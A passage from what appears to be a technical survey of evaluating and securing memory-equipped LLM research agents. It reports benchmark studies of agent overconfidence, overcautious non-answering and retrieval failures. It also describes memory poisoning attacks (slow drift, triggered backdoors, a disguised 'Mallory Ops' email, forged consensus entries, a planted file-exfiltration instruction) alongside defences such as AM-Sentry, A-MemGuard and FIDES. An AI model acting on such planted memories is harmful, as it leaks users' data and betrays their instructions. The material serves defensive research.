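System scores can also hide unreliability. Pass@k, a common metric, counts a task as solved if any of $k$ attempts succeeds. An agent that is right on 10% of independent attempts passes 65% of the time when $k$ is 10, but a user who runs it once has a 90% chance of getting a wrong answer.

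### Two ratios and how they mislead

For the trajectory, Mishra and colleagues define a progress rate (PR) and an effective information rate (EIR):

$$PR = \frac{\text{successful reasoning steps}}{\text{all reasoning steps}} \qquad\qquad EIR = \frac{\text{useful retrieved tokens}}{\text{all retrieved tokens}}$$

Suppose all ten actions in the run count as steps. A strict judge might credit only steps 6, 7 and 8, which found and recorded true facts about the right man, for a progress rate of 0.3. A lenient judge might also credit steps 3, 4, 5 and 10 because they brought the agent closer to the name Pohamba. That would raise the rate to 0.7, even though step 5 was a clear mistake.

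The effective information rate varies even more. It is 1% (40 of 4,000 tokens) if only the sentence linking Pohamba to Nujoma is useful, and 25% if the whole biography is. If "useful" means text that the agent used, the misread sentence from step 4 counts and the sentence about Nujoma doesn't, because none of the agent's notes mention him.

Clear rules for judges would narrow these ranges, but the measures would still have other problems. The progress rate gives every step equal weight, so a run with nine sound steps and one fatal error scores 0.9. Adding ten true but trivial notes to the run above would raise its strict score from 0.3 to 0.65. An agent that reads one short passage about Nujoma and answers "Sam Nujoma" can have an effective information rate of 100%, because the rate does not account for what the agent failed to retrieve. *InfoDeepSeek* (2025), a benchmark for agents that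 search the live web, reports the compactness of the retrieved information and the use of evidence as separate measures, alongside accuracy.

### Whether the agent had the evidence when it answered

Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, tried to make judgments about individual steps more consistent. Their benchmark, SeekBench, has 190 trajectories with over 1,800 steps, which three experts labelled in three rounds. The experts started with 12 kinds of label and kept the eight they could apply reliably.

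They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of labels on which two judges agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If 90% of steps deserve the same label, a judge that always gives that label agrees 90% of the time but has a kappa of 0. The experts' kappa was 0.81. GPT-4.1 mini had a kappa of 0.73 with the experts. It then labelled 28,493 trajectories from six versions of a 7B Qwen2.5 agent on seven question sets.

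For each turn $t$, the labels give an evidence state:

$$E_t = C_t + Q_t$$

$C_t$ is 1 if the retrieved evidence is clear, and $Q_t$ is 1 if it is sufficient. Evidence is good only when both are 1, which makes $E_t = 2$. Shao and colleagues call an agent overconfident if it answers without ever reaching good evidence, and overcautious if it reaches good evidence but doesn't answer.

| Agent | Overconfident | Overcautious |
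|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no search training | 63.1% | 3.0% |
| Same model, with examples in the prompt | 51.1% | 2.4% |
| DeepResearcher | 46.1% | 4.8% |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 4.7% |
| ASearcher | 34.3% | 4.4% |
| Search-R1 | 22.6% | 18.7% |

The last four agents learned to search by reinforcement learning, and together they were overconfident in 35.3% of trajectories. An appendix gives a much higher figure, with the same agents answering before they reached good evidence in 76.5% of trajectories. The two figures would be compatible if the 76.5% covered only trajectories that ended in an answer, but then the agents would have answered just 46% of the time. The 35.3% figure is safer to cite because it is explicitly defined, though neither figure describes search agents in general.

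The trained agents were more accurate when they answered with good evidence (31.6% correct) than when they answered without support (8.4%). The gap is partly due to the choice of questions, since Shao and colleagues had removed those that agents could answer without searching.

The labels also miss some premature answers, because the judge is told to assess whether the results answer the agent's search query, which may be only part of the user's question. A passage naming Nujoma is clear and sufficient for the query "first President of Namibia", so an agent that stops there and answers "Sam Nujoma" doesn't count as overconfident.

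SeekBench also scores groundedness, the share of reasoning steps whose factual claims all appear in the retrieved text. The untrained model with examples in its prompt scored 0.27, higher than any trained agent. Shao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning fails to develop grounded reasoning. But their rules count a step as ungrounded if it contains only a plan, so "Next, search for his successor" would score zero. This may partly explain why the agents all scored below 0.2 on planning.

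One of the paper's cases shows how difficult these judgments are. The question was who won the first *Celebrity Big Brother* on Channel 5. The agent found a passage saying that Jack Dee won the first series in 2001, wrote that it needed to clarify which series the question meant, searched further, and answered "Jack Dee". The paper presents this as a correct answer reached through ungrounded reasoning. But Channel 5 only took over the programme in 2011, and Paddy Doherty won its first celebrity series, so the reference answer was wrong and the agent was right to question which series was meant.

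Swapping parts between two agents requires fewer judgments about individual steps. When Search-R1 answered from evidence that the untrained model had gathered, it scored 3.5 F1 points higher than the untrained model had. Some of the untrained model's errors must therefore have come after the search.

### Never stored, not retrieved or ignored

Failures of persistent memory also come from different places. Suppose a user tells a research agent in March to use only peer-reviewed sources, and its June report cites company blogs. If the agent keeps a full log, a tester can find the cause by checking three things in order:

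1. **Is the instruction in the memory store?** If not, the agent either never stored it or lost it in a later update. Earlier versions of the record show which.
2. **Did the agent retrieve it for the June task?** If the instruction is in the store but not in the retrieved text, retrieval failed.
3. **Did the agent follow it?** If the retrieved text included the instruction, the agent ignored or misread it.

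The tester can then insert the instruction by hand and rerun the task. If the agent still cites blogs, better storage and retrieval wouldn't have been enough. Roh and Han's failure labels similarly separate agents that read too little from agents that went wrong after reading.

In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) varied how an agent stored and retrieved its memories. GPT-5 mini answered 1,540 questions from LoCoMo, a set of ten long conversations, using five retrieved entries for each question. The table shows accuracy for each combination of storage and retrieval method. "Both, reranked" means that GPT-5.2 chose the best entries from the other two retrieval methods.

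| What the agent stored | Search by meaning | Search by keyword | Both, reranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw conversation | 77.9% | 59.2% | 81.1% |
| Extracted facts | 72.2% | 49.4% | 77.3% |
| Session summaries | 70.1% | 62.7% | 73.3% |

The retrieval method mattered more than the form of storage. Average accuracy rose from 57.1% with keyword search to 77.2% with reranking. The paper reports a storage effect of 3 to 8 points, but the gap in the keyword column is 13. Raw text, which can be stored without using a model, scored highest in two of the three columns.

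A model also sorted the wrong answers by cause. Retrieval failures affected between 11% and 46% of all questions, depending on the combination, while failures to use a relevant memory affected only 4% to 8%. However, Yuan and colleagues count a fact that was never stored as a retrieval failure, so the retrieval figure combines the first two causes on the list above.

Their results still give some evidence of how storage affects retrieval. With reranking, retrieval failed on 11.4% of questions when the agent stored raw text, which loses nothing, compared with 15.1% when it stored extracted facts and 18.2% when it stored summaries. The extra failures must come from details that the agent dropped or stored in a form that was harder to find.

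### When the agent has to act on a memory

LoCoMo's questions are directly about the past, so they show the agent what to look for. In Shen, Li and colleagues' *Mem2ActBench* (2026), the user makes a request such as "book that flight", and the agent must work out which details are missing and find them in memory. The benchmark has 400 such tasks, built from 2,029 simulated sessions. Shen and colleagues tested seven memory systems with Qwen2.5 models of 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters.

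They sort the failures into five types:

- **Retrieval miss.** The necessary evidence isn't in the retrieved text.
- **Retrieved but unused.** The evidence is there, but the agent doesn't apply it.
- **Hallucinated default.** The user never specified a value, and the agent invents one instead of using the tool's default.
- **Lossless retention failure.** A long value, such as a web address, loses or changes some characters.
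- **Tool selection error.** The agent picks the wrong tool.

Retrieval misses were the most common failure even in the strongest systems. Unused evidence made up a larger share of failures in the better systems, as one would expect when more of the evidence reaches the agent. These categories don't distinguish facts that were never stored from facts that the agent failed to retrieve.

Shen and colleagues compared three conditions to see how much retrieval mattered. Without retrieval, the agent filled in the tool's parameters with an F1 score of 10.0. The best ordinary retrieval method raised the score to 30.7, and supplying the correct memories raised it to 53.8. They conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck. But supplying the correct memories added only 23 points over the best retrieval method and left the agent 46 points short of a perfect score, so much of the difficulty lay in using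 the memories. Some of the shortfall may come from strict matching or mistakes in the reference answers.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its first error

*MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) separates storage from retrieval by dividing the work of memory into four stages: writing a record, updating it, retrieving it and answering from it. It attributes a failure to the earliest stage that received a necessary fact and failed to pass it on.

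They tested an agent built on a 4B model with 1,711 questions about conversations that included images, and it got 467 wrong. For each failure, they replaced the output of one stage at a time with a correct version and checked whether the answer became right. This identified the source of 394 failures:

| Stage where the failure began | Share of the 394 |
|---|---|
| Writing | 18% |
| Updating | 10% |
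| Retrieving | 34% |
| Answering | 38% |

The method found no source for the other 73 failures. Answering was the most common single source, but 62% of the traced failures began earlier. These shares come from one small model with one memory system. Yuan and colleagues' results show how much the balance between sources of failure can change when only the retrieval method changes.

Jiang and colleagues then planted errors in the memory of a 30B model to see how each kind affected the answer. They compared each error with a harmless edit that only reordered the sentences in the same record. Removing a fact led to a wrong answer in 28% of cases, against 3% after the harmless edit. Replacing the fact with a plausible false value led to a wrong answer in 45% of cases, against 2% after the harmless edit.

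The agent cited the false record as evidence in 97% of the wrong answers caused by false values. A tester who only checks that the citation supports the answer would therefore miss the error, or blame the answering stage when the error began as the agent wrote the record. A false value raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when no other record contained the truth, but by 10 when other evidence still supported the right answer.

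### Changing one entry and running the task again

A replay test measures what a particular memory does. The tester runs the same task with the entry $m$ in memory and again without it, and compares the success rates:

$$\Delta_m = P(\text{success} \mid M) - P(\text{success} \mid M \setminus \{m\})$$

A negative value means the entry does harm. The tester can correct the entry instead of removing it, to see whether its false content caused the harm.

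One run of each version isn't enough, because a model can answer differently each time. If both versions have a true success rate of 50% and the tester runs each one ten times, chance alone will often produce a gap of 20 percentage points. With 100 runs of each, the typical chance gap is about 7 points.

After Jiang and colleagues planted errors, 267 answers became wrong. Restoring only the missing or altered fact corrected 209 of them. Another 55 were chance changes or also occurred after the harmless edit, and three stayed wrong. Without those checks, the researchers would have blamed the planted errors for all 267 failures, about 28% more than the 209 those errors clearly caused.

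*Magnolia* (2026), which describes an agent for computational chemistry, compared runs with memory switched on and off. On a task to configure a molecular docking program, a DeepSeek model without memory passed 1 of 10 checks in one run and 4 in another. All four runs with memory passed all 10. The answer key came from the memory store, so these scores show that the agent followed its memory but don't test whether the memory was right. The paper also reports that errors in the store spread to later work, and that correcting the store repaired the agent's behaviour without changing the model.

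Switching off all memory shows whether the store helps or harms, but not which entry is responsible. In *When Memory Lies* (2026), agents crossed a simulated grid where the positions of deadly holes could change. With an outdated map in memory, they died in 74.4% of runs, compared with 28.0% without memory. But agents without memory explored slowly and ran out of steps in about 32% of runs, so a tester who counted only deaths would overrate the memoryless agents. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) tests individual entries by replaying a task with a single memory and again with none. If the memory is harmful, a model compares the two trajectories and identifies the defect, such as a missing step or a wrong condition for stopping.

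Removing one entry can also give a falsely reassuring result. If memory holds two copies of the same false record, deleting either one may change nothing, because the agent can still retrieve the other. The tester would have to remove related entries together, which is difficult when the copies use different words.

### Failures that appear later

Many checks look at one step at a time, asking whether a new memory or a tool call looks suspicious. This can miss an attack that works gradually. Suppose a research agent's rule about sources changes in three small edits:

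| Version | Stored rule |
|---|---|
| 1 | Use peer-reviewed papers |
| 2 | Use peer-reviewed papers and preprints |
| 3 | Use preprints and expert reports |
| 4 | Use expert reports and company reports |

Each version of the memory keeps part of the one before it, but the last has nothing in common with the original. If a check lets each edit change the memory by up to $\theta$, then $T$ edits can change it by $T\theta$ without raising an alarm. Comparing each version with the original would catch the drift, but it would also flag edits made because users had changed their minds.

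An attack can also stay inactive until a trigger appears. A record that marks one person's requests as already approved has no effect until that person makes a request. If the trigger appears in 1% of tasks, a test with 50 independent tasks has a 61% chance of never including it. When the attack does work, the agent's action may look reasonable because it is consistent with the agent's memory.

In Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, one of the researchers describes a University of Calgary study of 2,614 simulated attack trajectories. The attacks used chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggers or slow drift. Slow-drift and backdoor attacks could escape evaluations that looked only at individual steps, and became apparent only in later interactions. Because the attacks were simulated, the study doesn't measure how often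 such evaluations fail against real attackers.

A test for delayed failures has to run over many sessions and record when the agent stored and retrieved each entry and what it did next. The first session isn't enough because, in MemoryDojo, tuned attacks often looked weaker there but did more damage later.

Chen and colleagues vary the timing of advice in their web-browsing tests for a similar purpose. Showing the advice once tests whether memory can start the agent on a different path, keeping it in view tests whether the change persists, and showing it late tests whether an agent already following a plan resists it. Using only one of these schedules would miss part of the effect.

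### How far to trust a model as judge

Most of these measurements rely on language models as judges to label answers or steps, and a judge can do well on one kind of label and badly on another. The judge used by Yuan and colleagues agreed with human annotators on whether an answer was correct in 92% of 200 cases. Their table shows 88% agreement on the causes of 200 failures, although the text gives 85%. The judge recognised only 23 of the 39 failures that annotators attributed to not using a retrieved memory, and labelled the other 16 as retrieval failures.

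This error could change the study's main conclusion. If a judge detects a share $s$ of true cases and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, the true rate $p$ follows from the observed rate $q$:

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

Based on the human labels, $s$ is 59% and $f$ is 5%. With raw text and reranking, the most accurate combination, the judge classed 33% of wrong answers as failures to use a memory. If the judge's error rates were the same for this combination, the corrected share would be about 52%. This estimate is rough because $s$ comes from only 39 cases, but it suggests that retrieval may no longer be the main problem once the retrieval method is good. For keyword search on extracted facts, the correction changes little, and retrieval failures are still the most common.

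Agents are poor judges of their own work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues found in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* that some agents that succeeded on 22% of tasks predicted a 77% success rate. Agents' predictions before starting a task distinguished success from failure better than their reviews of the finished work did. Asking agents to look for bugs gave the most realistic estimates.

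MemDoctor's repair system has a model check its own memory and answers. Without being told whether an answer was right, it corrected 94 wrong answers and made 44 right ones wrong. It also found nothing wrong in two-thirds of the cases where Jiang and colleagues had planted a false value. Checking an answer against memory can't reveal an error that every record repeats.

Mishra and colleagues add that judges are sensitive to the order of material in their prompts and tend to favour text that resembles their own. Results can therefore change when a laboratory updates the judging model. Researchers can limit this problem by naming the exact version, publishing the instructions, and checking a sample of each type of label against human judgments. An overall agreement rate isn't enough, as the 16 missed cases show.

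### Whether the tests require memory

A test can't measure an agent's memory if the agent can do well without using its memory. Search benchmarks have a similar weakness. *LiveBrowseComp* found that agents could answer up to 44.5% of BrowseComp questions without any tools, so a good BrowseComp score doesn't prove that an agent searches well.

LoCoMo does better on this point, at least for GPT-5 mini. Yuan and colleagues had the model answer each question with and without memory. With raw text and reranking, it answered 81.1% correctly, and memory improved the answer on 79.0% of all questions, so very few of its correct answers could have come from guessing or general knowledge.

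Shen and colleagues built a similar check into Mem2ActBench. They gave each request to a model without the conversation history and kept the task only if the model failed to produce the right tool call. Experts then reviewed 200 of the tasks and judged that 91.3% needed memory. If that sample is representative, about 35 of the 400 tasks don't need it. The results of this filter also depend on the model used, because a stronger model might guess details that a weaker one could not.

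Testers can allow for this by running each agent once without memory and once with the correct memories supplied. In Mem2ActBench, the best ordinary retrieval method gained 20.7 of the 43.8 points that memory could add for that agent, or about 47%.

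## Protecting memory and limiting the damage

A defence can act before the agent saves a record, while the record is in storage, when the agent retrieves it, before the agent acts on it, or after someone discovers the damage. An early check protects every later task, but it has to judge the record without knowing how the agent will use it. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a stored rule to prioritise urgent-looking emails. The rule looks sensible when the agent saves it and does harm only when a phishing email arrives.

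### Screening records before the agent saves them

Poisoned records are usually rare, which makes screening harder than a high detection rate suggests. Suppose an agent is about to save 10,000 records, of which 10 are poisoned. A screening tool detects 95% of poisoned records and raises a false alarm on 2% of harmless ones. On average it flags 9.5 poisoned records and 199.8 harmless ones, so the share of flagged records that are poisoned is:

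$$\frac{9.5}{9.5 + 199.8} \approx 4.5\%$$

The tool flags 21 good records for every poisoned one it catches. Deleting everything it flags would remove about 200 good records from the agent's memory. If the tool's errors are independent, it would still have a 40% chance of missing at least one poisoned record ($1 - 0.95^{10}$). The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% before half of the flagged records were poisoned.

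Judging a tool therefore requires its false alarm rate, which determines how many good records it would block, as well as its detection rate. OWASP's open-source Agent Memory Guard, which screens everything an agent reads from or writes to memory, detects 92.5% of attacks, according to Zorz in *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*. Deshmukh and Das argue in *MemShield* that no existing defence guarantees a limit on false alarms that still holds when the underlying language model changes.

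Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, measured how well screening protects agents and what drawbacks it has. They sent poisoned emails and calendar invitations to five memory agents, each tested with four models. One email, apparently from a client, introduced "Mallory Ops" as a new colleague who handled records, and asked the user to include her on proposals and contracts. Without a defence, the agents saved the planted content about 98% of the time, and it changed their behaviour about 60% of the time. PromptArmor, the best detector in the MPBench tests, caught 85% of the attacks worded as commands but only 6% of those worded as politely as the Mallory Ops email.

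Their own defence, AM-Sentry, has three saving policies of increasing strictness. The first asks a language model whether a record will be useful. The second has the model score the record from 0 to 1 on its origin ($o$), trustworthiness ($r$), type ($t$) and future use ($u$). Ordinary code then calculates a usefulness score $U$ and a vulnerability score $V$:

$$U = 0.6u + 0.4r \qquad\qquad V = t\,(1 - o)$$

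The agent saves the record if $U$ is above 0.4 and $V$ is below 0.6. The origin score is 1.0 for the user, 0.8 for a colleague, 0.5 for a client and 0.2 for an untrusted outsider. The type score is 1.0 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow, 0.1 for contact details and 0 for a fact.

These weights let many attacks through. If the model classifies the Mallory email as a workflow from a client, $V$ is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, well under the limit. Even an outright instruction from a client scores only 0.5. A false fact scores 0 whoever sent it, so only a low usefulness score can stop it. This helps explain why the second policy still admitted 70% to 84% of the attacks with Gemini-2.5-Flash, and at least 71% with GPT-5.4-mini.

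Under the strictest policy, a model applies a seven-item checklist and rejects any record that seems likely to change the agent's behaviour in a harmful way. A second model then looks for signs that planted text manipulated the first. This policy admitted an average of 15% of attacks with GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but 77% with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

AM-Sentry can also screen records when the agent retrieves them, removing any that are irrelevant, contradict trusted information, or contain directives from untrusted sources or unverifiable claims from outsiders. With both the strictest policy and the retrieval screen, attacks changed the agent's behaviour in under 12% of cases with the three stronger models and 20% with Llama.

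For the A-MEM agent, the strictest policy or the retrieval screen typically lowered the F1 score of its answers by only 0.01 to 0.04 out of 1, and the agent chose the right tool about as often as before. The losses were larger with Llama, which blocked many legitimate records, and for ExpeL, an agent that stores past trajectories instead of facts.

The utility test covered one simulated working week with 32 emails and calendar events, so it provides little evidence about records that become useful months later. Torres and colleagues chose the weights by intuition and tested only attackers who didn't know about the defence. The strictest policy also needs up to two model calls for every record, and retrieval screening adds more.

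Asking the user to approve each record avoids relying on a model's judgment, but Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, warn that repeated requests cause "confirmation fatigue". A user who sees 21 false alarms for every real one will probably start approving everything. A specific question such as "Copy mallory.ops@external-staffing.example on client contracts?" is easier to answer well than "Save this to memory?" because it shows the user what to check.

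### Memory that people have checked

In *VERIFICAGENT* (Nguyen, Desai and colleagues, 2025), experts check the agent's whole memory before the agent goes into use. The agent starts with notes from experts, practises on 50 Microsoft Office tasks, and records lessons from them. The experts then correct or delete false lessons and freeze the memory, so the working agent can read it but can't add to it.

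The team tested this process against attackers by giving the agent 60 malicious instructions of ten kinds, each in a single chat message. Two automatic filters stopped 47 of them. The other 13 reached the draft memory, including a rule never to ask permission before deleting old versions of files. Human reviewers removed all 13.

That result doesn't show that reviewers catch everything, because a reviewer who misses one bad record in five would still catch all 13 about 5% of the time. The test also counted an instruction as stored only if its wording survived almost unchanged, so it would have missed a reworded version with the same meaning. Many of the instructions were plainly dangerous, which probably made them easier to catch than a polite note with a false claim in it. An expert on PowerPoint couldn't tell from such a note that Mallory doesn't work for the company.

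The review also removes unintentional errors. OpenAI's computer-use agent completed 25% of 36 PowerPoint tasks without memory, 47.2% with uncorrected memory and 52% with corrected memory. Most of the gain therefore came from having expert notes and learned lessons, and correcting the lessons added about two tasks.

Reviewing 50 records took an hour by hand, but seven minutes (8.4 seconds per record) with a tool that highlighted suspicious phrases. At that speed, reviewing the 209 flagged records in the earlier example would take half an hour, and reviewing all 10,000 would take 23 hours. Reviewers may be able to spot a strange instruction in eight seconds, but they can rarely check a fact against its source that quickly.

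Freezing memory protects it from later attacks but stops the agent from learning. A frozen record naming Nangolo Mbumba as Namibia's president became false in March 2025, when Netumbo Nandi-Ndaitwah took office. Freezing works better for software procedures that rarely change than for research on current events.

### Keeping a record's history with it

An agent that keeps learning needs to track the source of each record. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes memory formats that attach a source, version, sensitivity level and date to each record when the agent writes it. If the false page about Geingob led to the record "First president: Geingob", these details would let someone find the record after learning that the page was wrong.

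The record of where a memory came from has to survive summarising. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that the model writes a summary of planted text in its own words, so the content looks the same as that of an honest summary. Its system signs each record and links every summary to the records behind it. It can then restrict sensitive actions that depend on an untrusted source, even after several rounds of summarising. According to Lin and colleagues, the guarantee holds only if the system gives the important links enough weight. If it underestimates how much a planted page influenced a summary, the summary loses the label marking it as untrusted.

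Provenance doesn't show whether a record is true. Lin and colleagues cite a study by Karunanidhi in which plain false statements got past content screening. Penalising untrusted sources more heavily restored accuracy in some cases, but it could also exclude correct evidence. A research agent faces this problem constantly because much of what it needs comes from unvetted websites.

Memory systems can also make claims sound more certain than they were. Lin and colleagues describe tests in which a user made a claim in one session and the agent recorded it more confidently in its notes. Editing the notes made the agents rely on the claim less in later sessions. This supports Nowaczyk's advice to separate scratch notes from durable knowledge. "Possibly Geingob?" is a reasonable scratch note because it can prompt another search, but the agent shouldn't store it as durable knowledge until it has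 found evidence for it.

Expiry dates limit how long a false record can do harm, provided the system chooses them well. Many systems keep the records that the agent has used most often or most recently. Lin and colleagues warn that such rules may preserve poisoned records and discard legitimate ones, since attackers write their text so that agents will retrieve it often. A summary should also inherit the expiry date of its source. Otherwise, each new summary of a poisoned record would keep the false information in memory for longer.

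*MemGuard* (2026), which is unrelated to A-MemGuard, applies similar maintenance to ordinary errors. Its system stores the results of checks with each record, along with how often the agent has used it and which other records it conflicts with. It uses this information to rank, merge or archive records as the agent works. *MemGuard* reports higher success rates than ReasoningBank, the strongest competing memory method it tested, in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The gains were 5.3 to 7.9 percentage points on WebArena's web tasks and 2.4 to 3.5 points on programming and command-line tasks. Checking records only when the agent wrote them produced just part of the improvement. The tests used ordinary tasks, so they don't show how well the method resists an attacker.

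### Comparing memories when the agent retrieves them

A-MemGuard, the defence that Wei and colleagues propose, waits until the agent retrieves a group of memories for a task. It asks the model to reason from each memory separately and converts each line of reasoning into a short chain of entities and relations. It then gives memory $m_i$ a score $s_i$ for how far its chain departs from the others, and keeps only the memories whose scores don't exceed a threshold $\tau$:

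$$M_{\text{val}} = \{\, m_i : s_i \leq \tau \,\}$$

Suppose four stored experiences concern suspicious emails, and three lead the model to check the sender while one leads it to reply at once. A-MemGuard gives the odd one out a high score, so the agent doesn't use it. A-MemGuard also saves the rejected reasoning in a separate store of "lessons". If the agent's next plan resembles one of them, the agent has to revise the plan.

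Wei and colleagues tested the method against AgentPoison on a health-records agent and a general-knowledge agent. Each agent ran on two models with two search methods, DPR and REALM. In the table, "attacks" is the share of attacks that affected the final result, and "accuracy" is accuracy on harmless tasks. The arrows show the change after adding A-MemGuard.

| Model and search method | Health attacks | Health accuracy | General attacks | General accuracy |
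|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, DPR | 100% → 36.2% | 83.0% → 71.3% | 36.0% → 23.3% | 63.0% → 76.7% |
| Llama, DPR | 100% → 36.2% | 62.5% → 63.8% | 48.1% → 42.9% | 51.9% → 66.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, REALM | 100% → 12.8% | 76.6% → 75.1% | 28.2% → 18.0% | 71.1% → 77.3% |
| Llama, REALM | 100% → 6.4% | 48.9% → 39.2% | 53.8% → 34.4% | 59.5% → 54.2% |

The abstract claims that attack success fell by over 95%, which matches the health agent's figures for retrieving poisoned records. Between 6% and 43% of attacks still succeeded when success was measured by the final result. Accuracy on harmless tasks fell in four of the eight cases, by up to 11.7 points, and rose in the other four, though the paper describes the loss of usefulness as minimal.

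Comparing more memories made the defence stronger. With Llama and DPR, the attack success rate against the health agent fell from 42.1% with two memories to 4.3% with eight, while accuracy rose from 46.8% to 66.0%. But the model reasons from each memory separately, so eight memories require about four times as much of this reasoning as two.

The method assumes that most of the retrieved memories are sound. An attacker can defeat that assumption by poisoning only a small part of the store. If a store of 10,000 records contains just three planted ones, and the agent retrieves those three along with one true record, the true one looks like the anomaly. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack that adds consistent forged entries until they become the consensus, and reports that A-MemGuard fails against it. An agent can also create a majority of bad records itself by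 saving new copies of a planted one, as agents did in the MemoryDojo tests.

The majority of records can also be wrong without an attacker. If five old records list Mbumba as Namibia's current president and one new record lists Nandi-Ndaitwah, a majority vote would favour the outdated answer. Checking the records' dates would help more here than a vote.

Torres and colleagues argue that the method is "inapplicable" to stores of plain facts, because facts offer no comparable lines of reasoning. The model can compare the steps in a past experience with those in similar experiences, but a record of Mallory's email address has no steps, and the agent may have no other record about her. *MemForm* (2026), which adapted A-MemGuard for its own tests, had to skip the comparison when only one record was available, because no consensus existed.

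"Inapplicable" may be slightly too strong. A-MemGuard has the model write the reasoning itself, so it can produce a chain of reasoning from a plain fact, and two of Wei and colleagues' tests used factual questions. If several records cover the same fact, the method could detect conflicts between them. Torres and colleagues didn't test it. But many useful facts appear in memory only once, and comparing records offers little protection for those.

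### Restricting what the agent can do

These defences all depend on recognising bad records, and each sometimes fails. Another approach is to assume that some planted text will reach the agent and to set rules that stop that text from controlling consequential actions. Like READ-GATE, these rules run in the software around the model, so the model can't skip them.

Information-flow control does this by attaching labels to data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual pair. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label marks it as public or secret. When the agent combines data, the result takes the most restrictive label of each kind:

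$$\ell_{\text{result}} = \ell_1 \sqcup \ell_2 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_n$$

The symbol $\sqcup$ combines labels into the least restrictive label that keeps all their restrictions. Combining trusted and untrusted text gives untrusted text, and combining public and secret text gives secret text. A finer system can label each document with the people allowed to read it. If Ana and Ben can read one document, and Ben and Cara can read another, only Ben can read a summary of both.

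FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, checks these labels before every tool call. Suppose the agent from the Namibia example reads the page about Nujoma that carries a planted instruction to send the user's files to an outside address. The labels develop as follows:

| Event | Label of the new content | Label of everything read so far |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks the question | Trusted, public | Trusted, public |
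| The agent reads the poisoned page | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public |
| The agent opens the user's files | Trusted, secret | Untrusted, secret |
| The agent tries to email the files | – | The software blocks the call |

If the email tool blocks calls made from untrusted context and calls that contain secret data, either rule is enough to stop the last step of the attack. This works even if nobody notices the planted instruction and the model treats it as genuine.

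FIDES can also hide untrusted text from the main model by storing the text in a variable and giving the model only the variable's name. A second, "quarantined" model with no tools reads the text and returns a limited kind of answer, such as a name or a date. The agent design CaMeL also uses this "Dual LLM" pattern.

Hiding text limits what the agent can do. Costa and colleagues call a task "data independent" if one fixed sequence of tool calls solves it whatever the data contain. The Namibia question nearly qualifies. The main model can plan to search for the first president, have the quarantined model extract the name as $x$, and search for "who succeeded $x$" without seeing the name. But a request to complete today's to-do list is "data dependent", because the right actions depend on what the list contains. The main model must then receive some information about the untrusted text, and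 each detail gives an attacker some influence.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, and with suitable policies it stopped every attack. Without the policy checks, attacks succeeded against every design they tested, including FIDES, so hiding text wasn't enough by itself. With policies enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. With the checks switched off, the extra machinery lowered task completion by 6.3% relative to the basic agent.

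These results depend on correct labels and policies. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), which introduces FIDES as an experimental feature for developers, lists a limitation that matters especially for retrieval agents. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the software treats it as trusted and public. If that tool reads persistent memory, a record planted by an untrusted web page could return in the next session as trusted data. Preventing this requires saving the label with the record.

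The second limitation is that one untrusted item makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes that item. A retrieval agent may read an unvetted web page in its first step, and every protected tool then stays unavailable or needs the user's approval, which brings back confirmation fatigue. An agent that only searches and writes reports can work within these limits more easily than one that also sends emails and edits files.

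Restricting an agent's actions also limits the damage from some errors that involve no attacker. Microsoft advises designers to assume that a model's mistake or a prompt injection could trigger anything the agent can do for its user. For example, software that requires approval before every deletion would still do so after compaction removed the user's instruction from the agent's memory. Labels alone don't prevent every mistake, since a model that has read only trusted data can still pick the wrong recipient. A fixed list of permitted recipients would block some of those errors.

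None of these rules stops an agent from repeating a false fact. An agent misled by the false page about Geingob would still answer "Nangolo Mbumba", because searching and answering are permitted actions. A label could warn the user that the answer rests on untrusted pages, but most correct answers from the web would carry the same label. Microsoft itself suggests ordinary tool-calling when an agent has no privileged tools and the worst outcome is "a wrong answer, not a wrong action". For many research agents, a wrong answer is the main danger, and preventing it requires better evidence.

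### Repairing memory after an attack

The safest first step after finding a poisoned record is to quarantine it, which means keeping it for investigation but excluding it from retrieval. The next step is to find everything the agent derived from it. Lin and colleagues list raw logs, summaries, search indexes, extracted lessons and shared stores as places where copies can survive. They also describe a system in which deleting a record withdraws any stored skill that relied on it from search until the skill is repaired.

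Removing a harmful record but not the records derived from it can leave most of the damage in place. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment by Shang and colleagues in which agents learned new skills from old ones over several rounds. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing every skill descended from them recovered more, but not all of it. The experiment used perfect knowledge of which skills came from which, but a real system would have to record or infer those links.

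Rollback restores an earlier snapshot of the whole memory, so it doesn't require anyone to trace individual records. But if an attack on 1 March comes to light on 31 March, restoring the February snapshot also discards a month of legitimate records. It might bring back information that the user has since asked the agent to delete, too. Lin and colleagues therefore define a correct rollback from the current memory $M_t$ to a snapshot $M_{t_0}$ as:

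$$L(\text{rollback}(M_t, t_0)) = P_t(L(M_{t_0}))$$

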